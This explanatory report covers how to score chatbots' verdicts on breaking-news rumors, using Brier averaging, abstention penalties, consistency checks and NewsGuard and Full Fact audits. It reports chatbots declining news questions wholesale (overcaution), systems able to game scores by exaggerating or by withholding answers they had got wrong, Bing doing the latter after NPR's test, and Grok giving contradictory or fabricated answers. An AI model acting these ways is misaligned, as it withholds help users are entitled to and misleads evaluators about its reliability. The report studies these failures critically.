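Suppose an evaluator registers 100 claims, half of which will prove true, and asks a chatbot about each one after 1, 3, 6 and 12 hours, stopping once the claim is settled. For simplicity, assume every true claim is settled after two hours and every false one after 14, close to the typical times in PHEME. The chatbot then answers once about each true claim and four times about each false one, so only 50 of its 250 answers concern true claims. A chatbot that gives every claim a 20% chance of being true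 scores 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for one that always says 50%. But on the answers given after one hour, when half the open claims were true, the 20% chatbot scores 0.34, which is worse than the other's 0.25.

Averaging the answers for each claim first, so that every claim counts equally, creates a different problem because it rewards exaggeration at the start. A true claim's score depends entirely on the one-hour answer, while for a false claim that answer is one of four. From the third hour on, a chatbot can safely answer 0%, since in this example any claim still open must be false. After one hour the honest answer is 50%, but answering 80% gives the best expected score, 0.10 instead of 0.16. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves a similar result for a Brier score that some forecasting sites used. When a question closed early, forecasts from its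 first days counted as if they had covered the whole period, so the score was no longer proper.

The remedy is to fix the times in advance and score every claim at every time, whether or not it has been settled. With N claims and T times:

Average score over time = sum of all (p − y)² / (N × T)

Each answer then has the same weight whatever happens later, so a chatbot again gets its best expected score by stating its true confidence. However, answers given after the facts are established mostly test whether the chatbot can find a published report. Evaluators should therefore report the score for each time beside the average, because a chatbot that is poor after one hour and excellent after twelve can have the same average as one that is mediocre throughout.

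Evaluators have to measure the time of each answer forward from registration. If they instead score the answer given "an hour before the claim was settled", they rely on a moment that nobody could have identified at the time. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) cautions against sorting forecasts this way.

Closing a test too early distorts calibration as well. If the evaluator in the example stopped after six hours and left out the open claims, a chatbot that had said 50% throughout would look far too cautious, because every scored claim had proved true. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found a mild version of this on Metaculus. The data included 35 events that had been settled before their questions were due to close, but not similar events that had yet to happen. Including the 35 raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by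 1.47 percentage points. For claims that remain open, the evaluator can report a range, as with accuracy. A claim rated at 70% will add 0.09 to the total if it proves true and 0.49 if it proves false.

### What a single outcome can show

If a chatbot gives a rumor a 70% chance of being true and the rumor proves false, the estimate was not necessarily wrong, because it left a 30% chance of that outcome. A single outcome can show that a stated probability was wrong only if the probability was 0% or 100%.

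Groups of claims provide better evidence than a single claim. If ten independent claims each had a 90% chance of being true, six or fewer would prove true only about 1% of the time. The chatbot that said 90% in the earlier example was therefore very probably overconfident. If it had said 70%, the same result would not be surprising, because six or fewer would prove true about 35% of the time.

*Outcome bias* is the habit of judging an answer by how the story turned out rather than by the evidence available when the chatbot gave it, and it favors exaggeration. Suppose a certain kind of rumor proves true 60% of the time, and one chatbot gives each such rumor a 60% probability while another gives it 95%. On any single rumor, the second chatbot has a 60% chance of getting the better Brier score, because its answer is closer whenever the rumor is true. Someone who checks one famous case will therefore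 usually prefer the worse chatbot. Over ten independent rumors, the second chatbot still has about a 17% chance of scoring better, but over 50 the chance is less than 1%.

Fifty claims about one raid do not provide that protection, because they are not independent. To check whether a difference between two chatbots could be luck, the evaluator can subtract one chatbot's score from the other's on each claim, then recalculate the average difference thousands of times on random samples of the events, keeping all the claims about an event together. Li, Li and Cong used a similar method, but sampled single questions. With about 1,500 questions, they found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1. A breaking-news test with 100 claims would probably miss a difference that small.

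## Scoring restraint: when a system should decline to give a verdict

A chatbot that gives a rumor a 70% chance of being true can tell the user that the rumor is true or that nobody can confirm it yet. Two chatbots that assign the same probabilities, and so have the same Brier scores, may choose different replies, so evaluators need to score that choice separately.

The decision can fail in two directions. A chatbot can give a firm verdict before the evidence supports one, or it can stay silent after the evidence has become sufficient. With evidence labels, an evaluator can count the two failures separately:

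- Premature verdicts = the share of "not yet verifiable" claims on which the chatbot gave a firm verdict, whether or not it later proved right
- Undue silence = the share of claims with the evidence label "true" or "false" on which the chatbot declined to give a verdict

A chatbot that refuses to discuss the news has a 0% rate of premature verdicts and a 100% rate of undue silence, while one that always picks a side has the reverse. Most chatbots fall in between, and making one more cautious usually reduces premature verdicts but increases undue silence. To judge whether that is an improvement, the evaluator has to decide how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict.

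### A penalty for wrong verdicts

Let t be the confidence that a firm verdict ought to require. The evaluator then scores each reply against the outcome label:

- Right verdict: 1
- No verdict: 0
- Wrong verdict: −t/(1 − t)

If the chatbot's preferred verdict has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the system's confidence in its verdict, is greater than t, the chosen threshold. With t = 0.8, a wrong verdict loses 0.8/0.2 = 4 points. A chatbot that is 60% confident would score 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 on average by answering, so it should decline.

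| Required confidence t | Penalty for a wrong verdict | Average score for answering at 60% confidence | Average score for answering at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

Confidence here means confidence in the verdict, whether that verdict is "true" or "false". One of the two always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so declining is never the better choice on a true-or-false claim when the threshold is 0.5 or lower. A test of breaking news needs a higher threshold.

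The rule comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, although exams for people have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Most tests of language models give zero both for a mistake and for "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in Nature, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Plain accuracy slightly favors OpenAI's o4-mini, which answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, over GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer mistakes because it often declines. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. The formula gives 3, which is the figure in the Nature version.)

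Kalai and colleagues want the evaluator to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, because a model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been given. That is fair to the model, but people who ask about a rumor don't mention a penalty, so they depend on how cautious the chatbot is by default. A breaking-news test should therefore put the question as a user would and apply the penalty only in scoring. A second run with the penalty stated would show whether the chatbot can be more careful when asked to be.

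The rule uses outcome labels, so a premature verdict that happens to be right earns a full point. Guessing when confidence is below the threshold loses points over many independent claims, but it may not over a few, so the share of premature verdicts should appear alongside the score.

### Error against coverage

A single score reflects one confidence threshold, and readers may prefer another. A curve of error rate against coverage shows the results at every threshold. *Coverage* is the share of claims on which a system gives a firm verdict, and the error rate is the share of those verdicts that prove wrong. To draw the curve, the evaluator ranks the system's verdicts from most to least confident, then calculates the error rate for the top verdict, the top two, and so on.

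Suppose a chatbot judges ten claims. Its four most confident verdicts are right, the next three include one mistake, and the last three include two.

| Verdicts given | Coverage | Error rate | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four most confident | 40% | 0% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Seven most confident | 70% | 14% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| All ten | 100% | 30% | 0.4 | −0.5 |

At t = 0.5 the chatbot does best by answering seven, and at t = 0.8 by answering only four. The score follows directly from the curve:

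Average score = coverage × (share of verdicts that are right − t)/(1 − t)

A chatbot that always declines scores zero, and one that answers beats it only if more than a share t of its verdicts are right. A curve of error rate against coverage, the share of claims answered, also allows a fair comparison between a chatbot that answers often and one that often declines, because it shows their error rates at the same coverage. If a chatbot's confidence ranking is useless, the curve is roughly flat, and answering fewer claims does not reduce the error rate.

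High accuracy on answered claims can be less impressive than it looks when the test is small. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a system that searches the web and academic papers, runs code where that helps, and then labels each claim "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain". The system gave a verdict on 93.7% of the claims, and 97.8% of those verdicts were right. But the test had only 95 claims, of which the system got 87 right, got two wrong and declined to judge six.

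A simpler system, which used the same model with web search and always answered, got 93 claims right and two wrong. The other system declined six claims and still got two wrong, so the simpler one scores higher under the penalty rule at every threshold.

Yang points out that five of the six declined claims rested on web pages, news or forums, which the system classifies as the weakest kind of outside evidence. This does little to show that the system recognizes weak evidence, since most of the claims it answered rested on the same kind. Declining claims also had little chance to prevent errors, because the test used settled facts from fields such as science, history and geography, and the underlying model, GPT-5.4, judged 96.8% of them correctly without any tools. The test therefore doesn't show whether a system that declined six of these 95 claims would be usefully cautious about an hour-old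 rumor.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

Declining a question scores zero, so a model that responded well to the penalty rule would answer less often as the threshold t rose and would never score below zero for long. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, stating the threshold in each question. All four declined more often at higher thresholds, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 they all scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

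The researchers had each model answer twice, compare its two answers, and decline if they disagreed. With the rule stated, this simple check improved every model's score at every penalty. In breaking news, it has the same weakness as other forms of repeated questioning, because both answers may rely on the same mistaken source.

Smaller models seem to react to the wording of the instruction and hardly at all to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they declined 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the rate, but it reduced it by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

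One model made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions, such as answering at a high threshold after refusing at a lower one. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold, but their decisions still barely changed with the threshold.

These models are far weaker than the ones behind popular chatbots, and the four that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, though not enough. Moon's warning about measurement applies more widely. A high rate of declining does not show that a model is weighing its confidence, because one added line can produce it. An evaluator who offers "not yet verifiable" as a reply option may therefore create much of the caution that the test records. Evaluators can avoid this by asking each question in a user's own words, with no list of options.

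If models follow the rule badly, a developer can enforce it outside the model by estimating the probability that each answer is right and showing only answers whose probability is above the threshold. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this approach with training the model to decline. They used Qwen3-14B, the model that Lu and Setiawan tested, and thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

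When Qwen was told only the threshold, it answered 79% of 2,000 trivia questions and got 43% of those wrong. Filtering its answers by its own calibrated estimate of whether each was right cut coverage to 20.2% and the error rate to 23.0%. A separate copy of the model, trained to predict which answers were right, raised coverage to 30.9% and cut the error rate to 14.5%. Almost all of the coverage gain came from the higher threshold, where the filter had let through only two answers. At the lower threshold, both methods let through answers to about 40% of the questions, and the error rate fell from 23.0% with the filter to 16.2% with the trained copy. This is clearer evidence than the coverage gain that the trained copy was better at selecting correct answers.

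Training the model to decline, with rewards based on the penalty rule, gave inconclusive results. Terven and colleagues compared three changes to the training. Each helped on average, but the effects varied so much between runs that they could be due to chance.

The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions that it had not trained on. It answered 9.5% of them, got 43% of those wrong and scored below zero. Some of this was due to the automatic grader rejecting valid answers, and after a partial review by hand the score was only just negative. Moon found a similar problem at t = 0.75, where a threshold set on one collection of trivia questions scored worse on another collection than declining every question would have. A news event is likely to differ from old trivia more than two sets of trivia differ from each other, so a developer who sets a chatbot's caution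 using old questions has little reason to expect that setting to work during an emergency.

An evaluator can use this idea to find out why a chatbot scores badly. The evaluator asks the chatbot for its probabilities and calculates what the chatbot would have scored if it had given a verdict only when its confidence was above t. If that score is much better than the score for its actual replies, the chatbot's probabilities are useful but it is bad at deciding when to give a verdict. If both scores are poor, the problem is more likely to be the probabilities.

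### How often chatbots decline to answer about false news

Since July 2024, NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* has recorded how often chatbots decline to answer questions about false claims circulating at the time. Analysts put each claim to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. They sort the replies into debunks, non-responses and misinformation. "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" counts as a non-response, and repeating the claim with only a note of caution counts as misinformation.

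NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of chatbot replies that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. According to NewsGuard, chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer, so they began to repeat what they found on unreliable sites. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that in 2024 developers had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics.

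NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) also gives a broader failure rate that counts non-responses as failures. This rate fell from 49% to 35% as debunks rose from 51% to 65%, so chatbots improved on this measure but got worse on the narrower one, even though both are based on the same replies.

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the number of declined replies per 100 fell by 31, while debunks rose by 14 and falsehoods by 17. If the additional answers account for the whole change, about 45% of them were right. Under the penalty rule, they improve the average score only if t is below 0.45, which is lower than any sensible threshold for a true-or-false claim. At t = 0.8, the average score falls from −0.21 in 2024 to −0.75 in 2025. Both are worse than the zero a chatbot would score by never answering.

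The rise in falsehoods looks much less certain in light of other months. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the figures for the first edition, in July 2024. NewsGuard (2025) and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) give those for the summer of 2025.

| Edition | Repeated the falsehood | Declined | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
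| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The share of falsehoods fell from 30% to 20% between July 2024 and July 2025, but nearly doubled between August 2024 and August 2025. Each edition has only ten claims, so a few hard ones can change the result a great deal. The drop in how often systems declined to answer is much better established, because the rate was near 30% in both 2024 editions and 12% or below in all three 2025 editions.

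In January 2026, NewsGuard found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time, within the range found in earlier editions. The newest edition, for May 2026, tested the same 11 chatbots, but NewsGuard's public summary doesn't include an overall rate. Both editions tested ChatGPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It says AI developers use its data to fine-tune their models and add safeguards, so it gains if the problem looks serious. It also now offers a news chatbot. This interest is a reason to want independent researchers to repeat the tests, though it does not make the figures wrong. Repeating them is difficult because a claim becomes easier to debunk as reporting accumulates. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard gives this as one reason later attempts produce different results,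 and says it has supplied researchers with fresher claims and prompts on request.

The choice of claims is a bigger limitation for anyone studying restraint. Every claim is false, so a chatbot that refused every question would score perfectly on the headline measure. It would repeat no falsehoods, and the test includes no true reports for it to miss. The broader failure rate, by contrast, treats "I can't confirm this" as just as bad as spreading the lie. It also counts a chatbot as failing when it refuses a request to write propaganda, even though that refusal is based on safety rather than the strength of the evidence.

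### When one mistake is worse than the other

The rule so far penalizes all wrong verdicts equally, but there are two kinds. *False confirmation* is calling a false claim true, or a fake or miscaptioned image genuine. *False denial* is calling a true claim false, or a genuine image fake, as ChatGPT did with Maduro's capture. In an emergency, one can do much more harm than the other, and which is worse depends on the claim.

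If a post says that a dam has failed and people should leave the valley, a false denial may keep them there, while a false confirmation sends them on an unnecessary journey. If a post names the man in a photo as a gunman, a false confirmation may put an innocent person in danger. An evaluator can therefore set separate penalties, C for false confirmation and D for false denial. If a correct verdict earns one point and declining earns zero, calling the claim true scores better on average than declining when its probability of being true is above C/(1 + C), and calling it false does when that probability is below 1/(1 + D).

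| Claim | Penalty for false confirmation | Penalty for false denial | Call it true above | Call it false below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dam has failed | 4 | 19 | 80% | 5% |
| This man is the gunman | 19 | 4 | 95% | 20% |

If the gunman claim and the dam claim each have a 10% chance of being true, the chatbot should rate the gunman claim false but not the dam claim. If each has a 90% chance, it should confirm the dam failure but decline to confirm the gunman.

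Declining can also do harm, because people waiting for an answer about the dam lose time. If declining loses one point instead of scoring zero, the threshold for confirming the failure drops from 80% to 60%, because at 60% answering and declining both average −1.

No choice of these numbers is neutral. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues observe that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for an elevator, and that OpenAI's guidance only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. They call penalties based on real harm impractical, because they would depend on the problem, the application and the users. That objection is good for a general trivia test but weaker for breaking news, where an evaluator could sort most claims into a few types, such as safety warnings, accusations against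 named people, and casualty figures.

Emergency managers, fact-checkers and people who have lived through such events are better placed to set the penalties than AI companies, which could favor penalties that suit their products. The evaluator should publish the penalties before the test, then rescore the results with higher and lower ones. If the ranking of two chatbots reverses at some threshold, as it does at 0.45 for the chatbots of 2024 and 2025 in NewsGuard's data, readers need to know that threshold.

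### What a cautious answer should contain

"I can't verify that" and a careful summary of the evidence both count as declining and score zero, but only the summary helps the person asking. A useful cautious answer states what is known, what is not known, and what would settle the question. For the imaginary bridge collapse at 9:10, it might read: "One post from 9:00 says the bridge has collapsed. I found no confirmation from the transport ministry or any news agency as of 9:10. A ministry statement, or a photo that someone has matched to the location, would settle it." If people could be in danger, the answer should also say where official warnings appear and what they can safely do in the meantime, which reduces the harm of having no verdict.

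Tracing a claim to its origin often helps readers more than a general warning. Huo reports that when NPR asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it replied that the numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not audited data. That answer is useful even though it doesn't establish the true number.

Morgan Wack told NPR that caveats that come late in an answer, like Meta AI's about Ukrainian soldiers in France, are better than nothing but do little for a reader who has to scroll past repeated disinformation to find them. A system should therefore state in its first sentence that an unsettled claim is unconfirmed.

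An evaluator can turn this into a short checklist, with one point each for an opening that gives the claim's status, an accurate account of the evidence, the main gap in that evidence, and a realistic way to close it. Two people should score each answer against the saved pages. The checklist score should stay separate from the penalty score, or a chatbot could offset wrong verdicts by expressing uncertainty well. A cautious answer can also contain errors, such as a false detail under "what is known". The BBC and European Broadcasting Union's toolkit on AI answers to news questions offers a workable standard for these errors, counting an issue as significant if it could materially mislead the user. It reports that 45% of the answers in the broadcasters' research had at least one significant issue.

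### Whether rewarding restraint rewards evasion

Companies have a reason to like a test that rewards declining, since a chatbot that doesn't answer can't embarrass them. This is a valid objection to any test that counts only mistakes or only the rate of declining, and a partly valid one to the penalty rule. Under that rule, always declining scores zero, which at high thresholds was higher than the score of any of the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested, so a chatbot that never answers might have ranked first at t = 0.9.

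Lowering the threshold until every real chatbot scores above zero would hide the problem, because it would also reduce the penalty for premature verdicts. It is better to report the parts of the score separately. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, proposes publishing the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers alongside measures of calibration. Ravikumar also distinguishes declining because the evidence is weak from refusing on safety grounds and from giving a partial answer. Evaluators of breaking-news fact-checking need the same distinctions when they code replies, since a reply such as "I don't discuss elections" is not a judgment about evidence.

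The strongest protection against rewarding indiscriminate refusal is to include many claims that the evidence has already settled and check whether the chatbot declines less often on those. The evaluator can subtract the chatbot's rate of declining on settled claims from its rate on "not yet verifiable" ones. A chatbot that declines 80% of the unverifiable claims and 10% of the settled ones scores 70 points. A chatbot that always declines or never declines scores zero, as would a program that always answered "ambiguous" in LiveFact. A chatbot that avoids whole subjects, as most did in 2024, would also score close to zero if those subjects were equally common in both groups.

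This comparison would also show when a system has lowered its error count just by withholding answers to questions it is known to have got wrong. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, according to Huo. A repeat of the test would record fewer falsehoods, even if Bing had become no better at telling true stories from false ones.

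## What can be measured before the facts are settled

It may take weeks to establish whether a claim is true, and some claims are never settled. In the meantime, an evaluator can check whether a chatbot contradicts itself, whether its sources support what it wrote, and whether its answer changes when new evidence arrives. These checks can expose a fault the same day, but a chatbot can pass them all and still be wrong.

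### Asking the same question many times

If a chatbot calls a claim true in 30 of 100 replies and false in the other 70, at least 30 replies are wrong, whatever the facts turn out to be. The smaller share is the lowest possible error rate. However, a chatbot that gives the same verdict all 100 times may still be wrong every time.

Grok's replies during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran show how much a chatbot's answers to the same question can differ. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from June 12 to 15. The lab used GPT-4.1 to help identify about 130,000 posts on the conflict, nearly half of which dealt with misinformation and verification.

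One AI-generated video, which supposedly showed Tel Aviv's airport in ruins, reached 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. About 3% more said the damage was real but at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also said the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

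At that rate, if two people each asked Grok once, there was about a 43% chance that only one would get a confirmation (2 × 0.31 × 0.69, treating the replies as independent). Some of this variation may have been justified, because users worded their questions differently and asked at different times. The contradictions within a single minute are the clearest evidence of a fault, because the available information can hardly have changed in that time.

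Grok handled another viral claim much more steadily. A post seen over four million times claimed that Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, was an Israeli asset and safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 replies and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify this. The post's author had published the same post earlier as an April Fool's joke, which was public evidence against the claim. Grok's consistency could therefore reflect either good restraint or a repeated failure to find that evidence. The airport question also differed because it required Grok to interpret a video, which brings its own errors.

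Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its new benchmark, applies a similar test to ordinary questions. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analyzed the answers to 22 of them, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, but in a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

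Under the benchmark, answers should stay materially the same over time and across different wordings of a question. During breaking news, only consistency across wordings should be required, because a good answer at 9:10 may be a bad one at 11:00. An evaluator should therefore ask the question several times within a few minutes, in separate conversations and different wordings, and treat later answers as a separate batch.

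### Probabilities that contradict each other

Even a chatbot that gives the same answer every time can contradict itself across related claims, and an evaluator can detect this before the facts are known. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that a video shows an airport damaged by a missile last night, but only a 40% chance that a missile damaged the airport last night. The first claim can't be true unless the second is, so it can't be more likely.

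Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules of this kind. The simplest is that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 100%. To measure how badly a forecaster breaks a rule, they calculate the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against its probabilities. If the forecaster gives a claim the probability p and its opposite the probability n:

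Guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n))

The profit is zero when p and n add up to 1. If p is 50% and n is 60%, the profit is about 0.01, which the researchers set as the threshold for failing. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, failed on 58% of the pairs built from questions on forecasting sites.

Some consistency rules predicted later accuracy much better than others. One of the best was that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A is true, must equal the probability that both are true. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. Part of the link exists because better models are both more consistent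 and more accurate. Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent did not reliably improve their accuracy.

A chatbot can pass many of these checks without any knowledge. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything satisfies several rules, and going by their formulas, it satisfies seven of the ten. It fails the multiplication rule because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%, which is another reason to include that rule in a test.

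In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on a rule that suits rumors because it involves judging a source from its record. Suppose a chatbot estimates a 60% chance that a source is careful, a 90% chance that the source's report is true if the source is careful, and a 30% chance that it is true if the source is careless. The chatbot should then give the report a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% chance of being true. If it answers 85% when asked directly, its answers conflict.

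On average, the answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within about two percentage points of the models' own calculated figures. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because at least one of two conflicting figures must be wrong. An evaluator can still use the gap to decide which answers to examine first.

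Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from changes in wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much of Gemini's gap remained whatever the wording. The models received all the relevant records in the prompt, so the test didn't measure how well they find evidence.

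A chatbot's probabilities can be coherent even when they rest on a false premise. For example, a chatbot that trusts a hoax could give a 95% chance that the airport was struck and a 90% chance that the video shows the strike. Those figures are consistent with each other even if the airport is untouched.

### Whether the sources support the answer

An evaluator can check a chatbot's citations as soon as it replies. Amani and colleagues did this by looking for each statement in saved copies of the cited pages. The evaluator has to check the exact claim, because a source can be accurate and relevant without supporting the chatbot's verdict.

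Another AI-generated video from June 2025 showed buildings collapsing after an alleged Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. Grok repeatedly replied that the video appeared to be real, citing reporting by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. According to DFRLab, the reporting was factual but did not establish that the video was genuine. A checker who asked only whether the cited articles were reliable and on topic would have passed the reply.

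A source can also support a statement exactly and still be false. Full Fact asked chatbots whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, then added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. This was untrue, and the model's links led to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks. The evaluator therefore needs to ask whether the page makes the claim and how its writer could know it.

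Bad sourcing and factual error are different faults. Public broadcasters reviewed about 3,000 chatbot answers and found serious sourcing errors in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%, according to Particle News' *global study finds ai assistants misstate news in nearly half of responses*. So at least 11% of the answers had serious sourcing errors without a major inaccuracy. Evaluations should report a citation score in addition to the accuracy score.

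There is some evidence that models choose sources for the wrong reasons. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reviews one experiment in which models preferred institutions to individuals and social media until the less credible source's claim appeared several times. Another study in the review found that models relied on a source's popularity about twice as much as on its reliability. Both tendencies would be harmful in the first hours of a story, when many accounts may repeat one post.

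### Whether answers move when evidence arrives

An evaluator can test how a chatbot responds to evidence by asking it for a probability before and after giving it new information. Jhang did this with everyday scenes. Wet ground and people with umbrellas suggest rain, for example, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. In all 15 combinations of model and settings in the main tests, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points.

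Jhang then introduced the same information with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned". The models moved clearly less in 13 of the 15 combinations, by 2 to 9 points. Discounting hearsay is sensible, but the models also moved in the wrong direction more often in the seven combinations where Jhang reports reversals, which is harder to defend.

The scenes were labeled with the direction the models should move but not how far, so Jhang makes no claim about whether they moved far enough. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses changes in human forecasts as the standard and concludes that models move too little, although Jhang notes that the paper's main text does not directly compare the size of the models' changes with the size of people's changes.

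He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose a test that needs no human standard. If a chatbot gives 100 rumors a 70% chance and can expect its average to reach 80% an hour later, it should have said 80% at the start. Some ratings should rise and others fall, but nobody should be able to predict the average change from the first rating. To check this, the evaluator fits a line through the results:

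Change in rating = a + M × first rating

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be close to zero. A positive score means that high ratings tend to rise relative to low ones, a sign that the chatbot is reinforcing its existing view. He et al. found positive scores in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject when models reasoned step by step. On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. But the models are now old, and the experiments mostly tested whether they reinforced their existing views while reasoning, not how they responded to fresh evidence from a search.

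A chatbot that never changes its answer gets a perfect score of zero on this test, so the evaluator also has to check that the chatbot updates its answer when strong evidence appears. As with scores averaged over time, the evaluator should ask again about every claim, settled or not, because claims that stay unsettled are more often false and a sensible chatbot would lower its ratings for them.

Even the right response to new evidence can lead to a wrong answer. If a normally reliable agency mistakenly reports that an airport has closed, a good chatbot should raise its estimate of the probability of a closure, even though this moves the estimate further from the truth.

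### Judging early evidence and repeating a fact-check

The most decisive new evidence is often a published fact-check. A chatbot that finds one and repeats it is useful, but it has not shown that it can judge a claim before anyone else has. For example, a Community Note about the airport video was visible by 2:39 p.m. US Eastern time, and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, and its accuracy improved, although some replies still described the footage as real. The video had not changed, so the improvement probably came from the note.

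To capture this effect, reporters in Full Fact's 2026 trial repeated their questions after publishing each article. The total of 39 major errors from the first five months matches the number of entries in two lists, 33 from before publication and six from after. An entry can cover several chatbots. The table gives some of the cases that Full Fact describes both before and after publication.

| Subject of the question | Wrong before publication | After publication |
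|---|---|---|
| Fake photo of a Ryanair plane window | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three correct |
| Campaign video in Bengali, miscaptioned as an election victory | Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both correct |
| Fake photo of Jewish charity ambulances on fire | Grok | Correct, citing Full Fact |
| Fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | Grok correct, both Gemini models still wrong |
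| March from September 2025, presented as one from May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrong |
| Fake video of a cost-of-living protest | Grok | Still wrong |
| Claim that the UK had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani | Grok, which invented a quotation from him | Quotation gone, but Grok denied that he was mayor |

Five of the six later errors were early ones that persisted, and the sixth was Grok's new mistake about Mamdani. Full Fact describes the later answers for only some of the claims, so the chatbots may not have corrected all the other early errors. It also doesn't give the total number of questions, so neither list can be used to calculate an error rate.

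With complete records, questioning a chatbot before and after a fact-check is published can separate the two abilities. The score before publication measures how well the chatbot judges early evidence, and the improvement afterwards measures how much it gains from the published answer. A chatbot that goes from 40% to 90% is good at finding fact-checks and poor at working without them. One that scores 80% both times may be better for someone who asks in the first hour.

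Asking once at each stage is not enough, because an inconsistent chatbot can appear to correct itself by chance. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer 31% of the time at random, close to Grok's rate for the airport video. Of the claims it gets wrong at first, it will get 69% right the second time even if nobody publishes anything. Some of the corrections Full Fact describes were clearly not luck, because the chatbots cited its articles. For the rest, an evaluator would need to ask several times at each stage. They should also ask again about similar claims that have no published fact-check, since other evidence that accumulates in the meantime could also lead a chatbot to correct itself.

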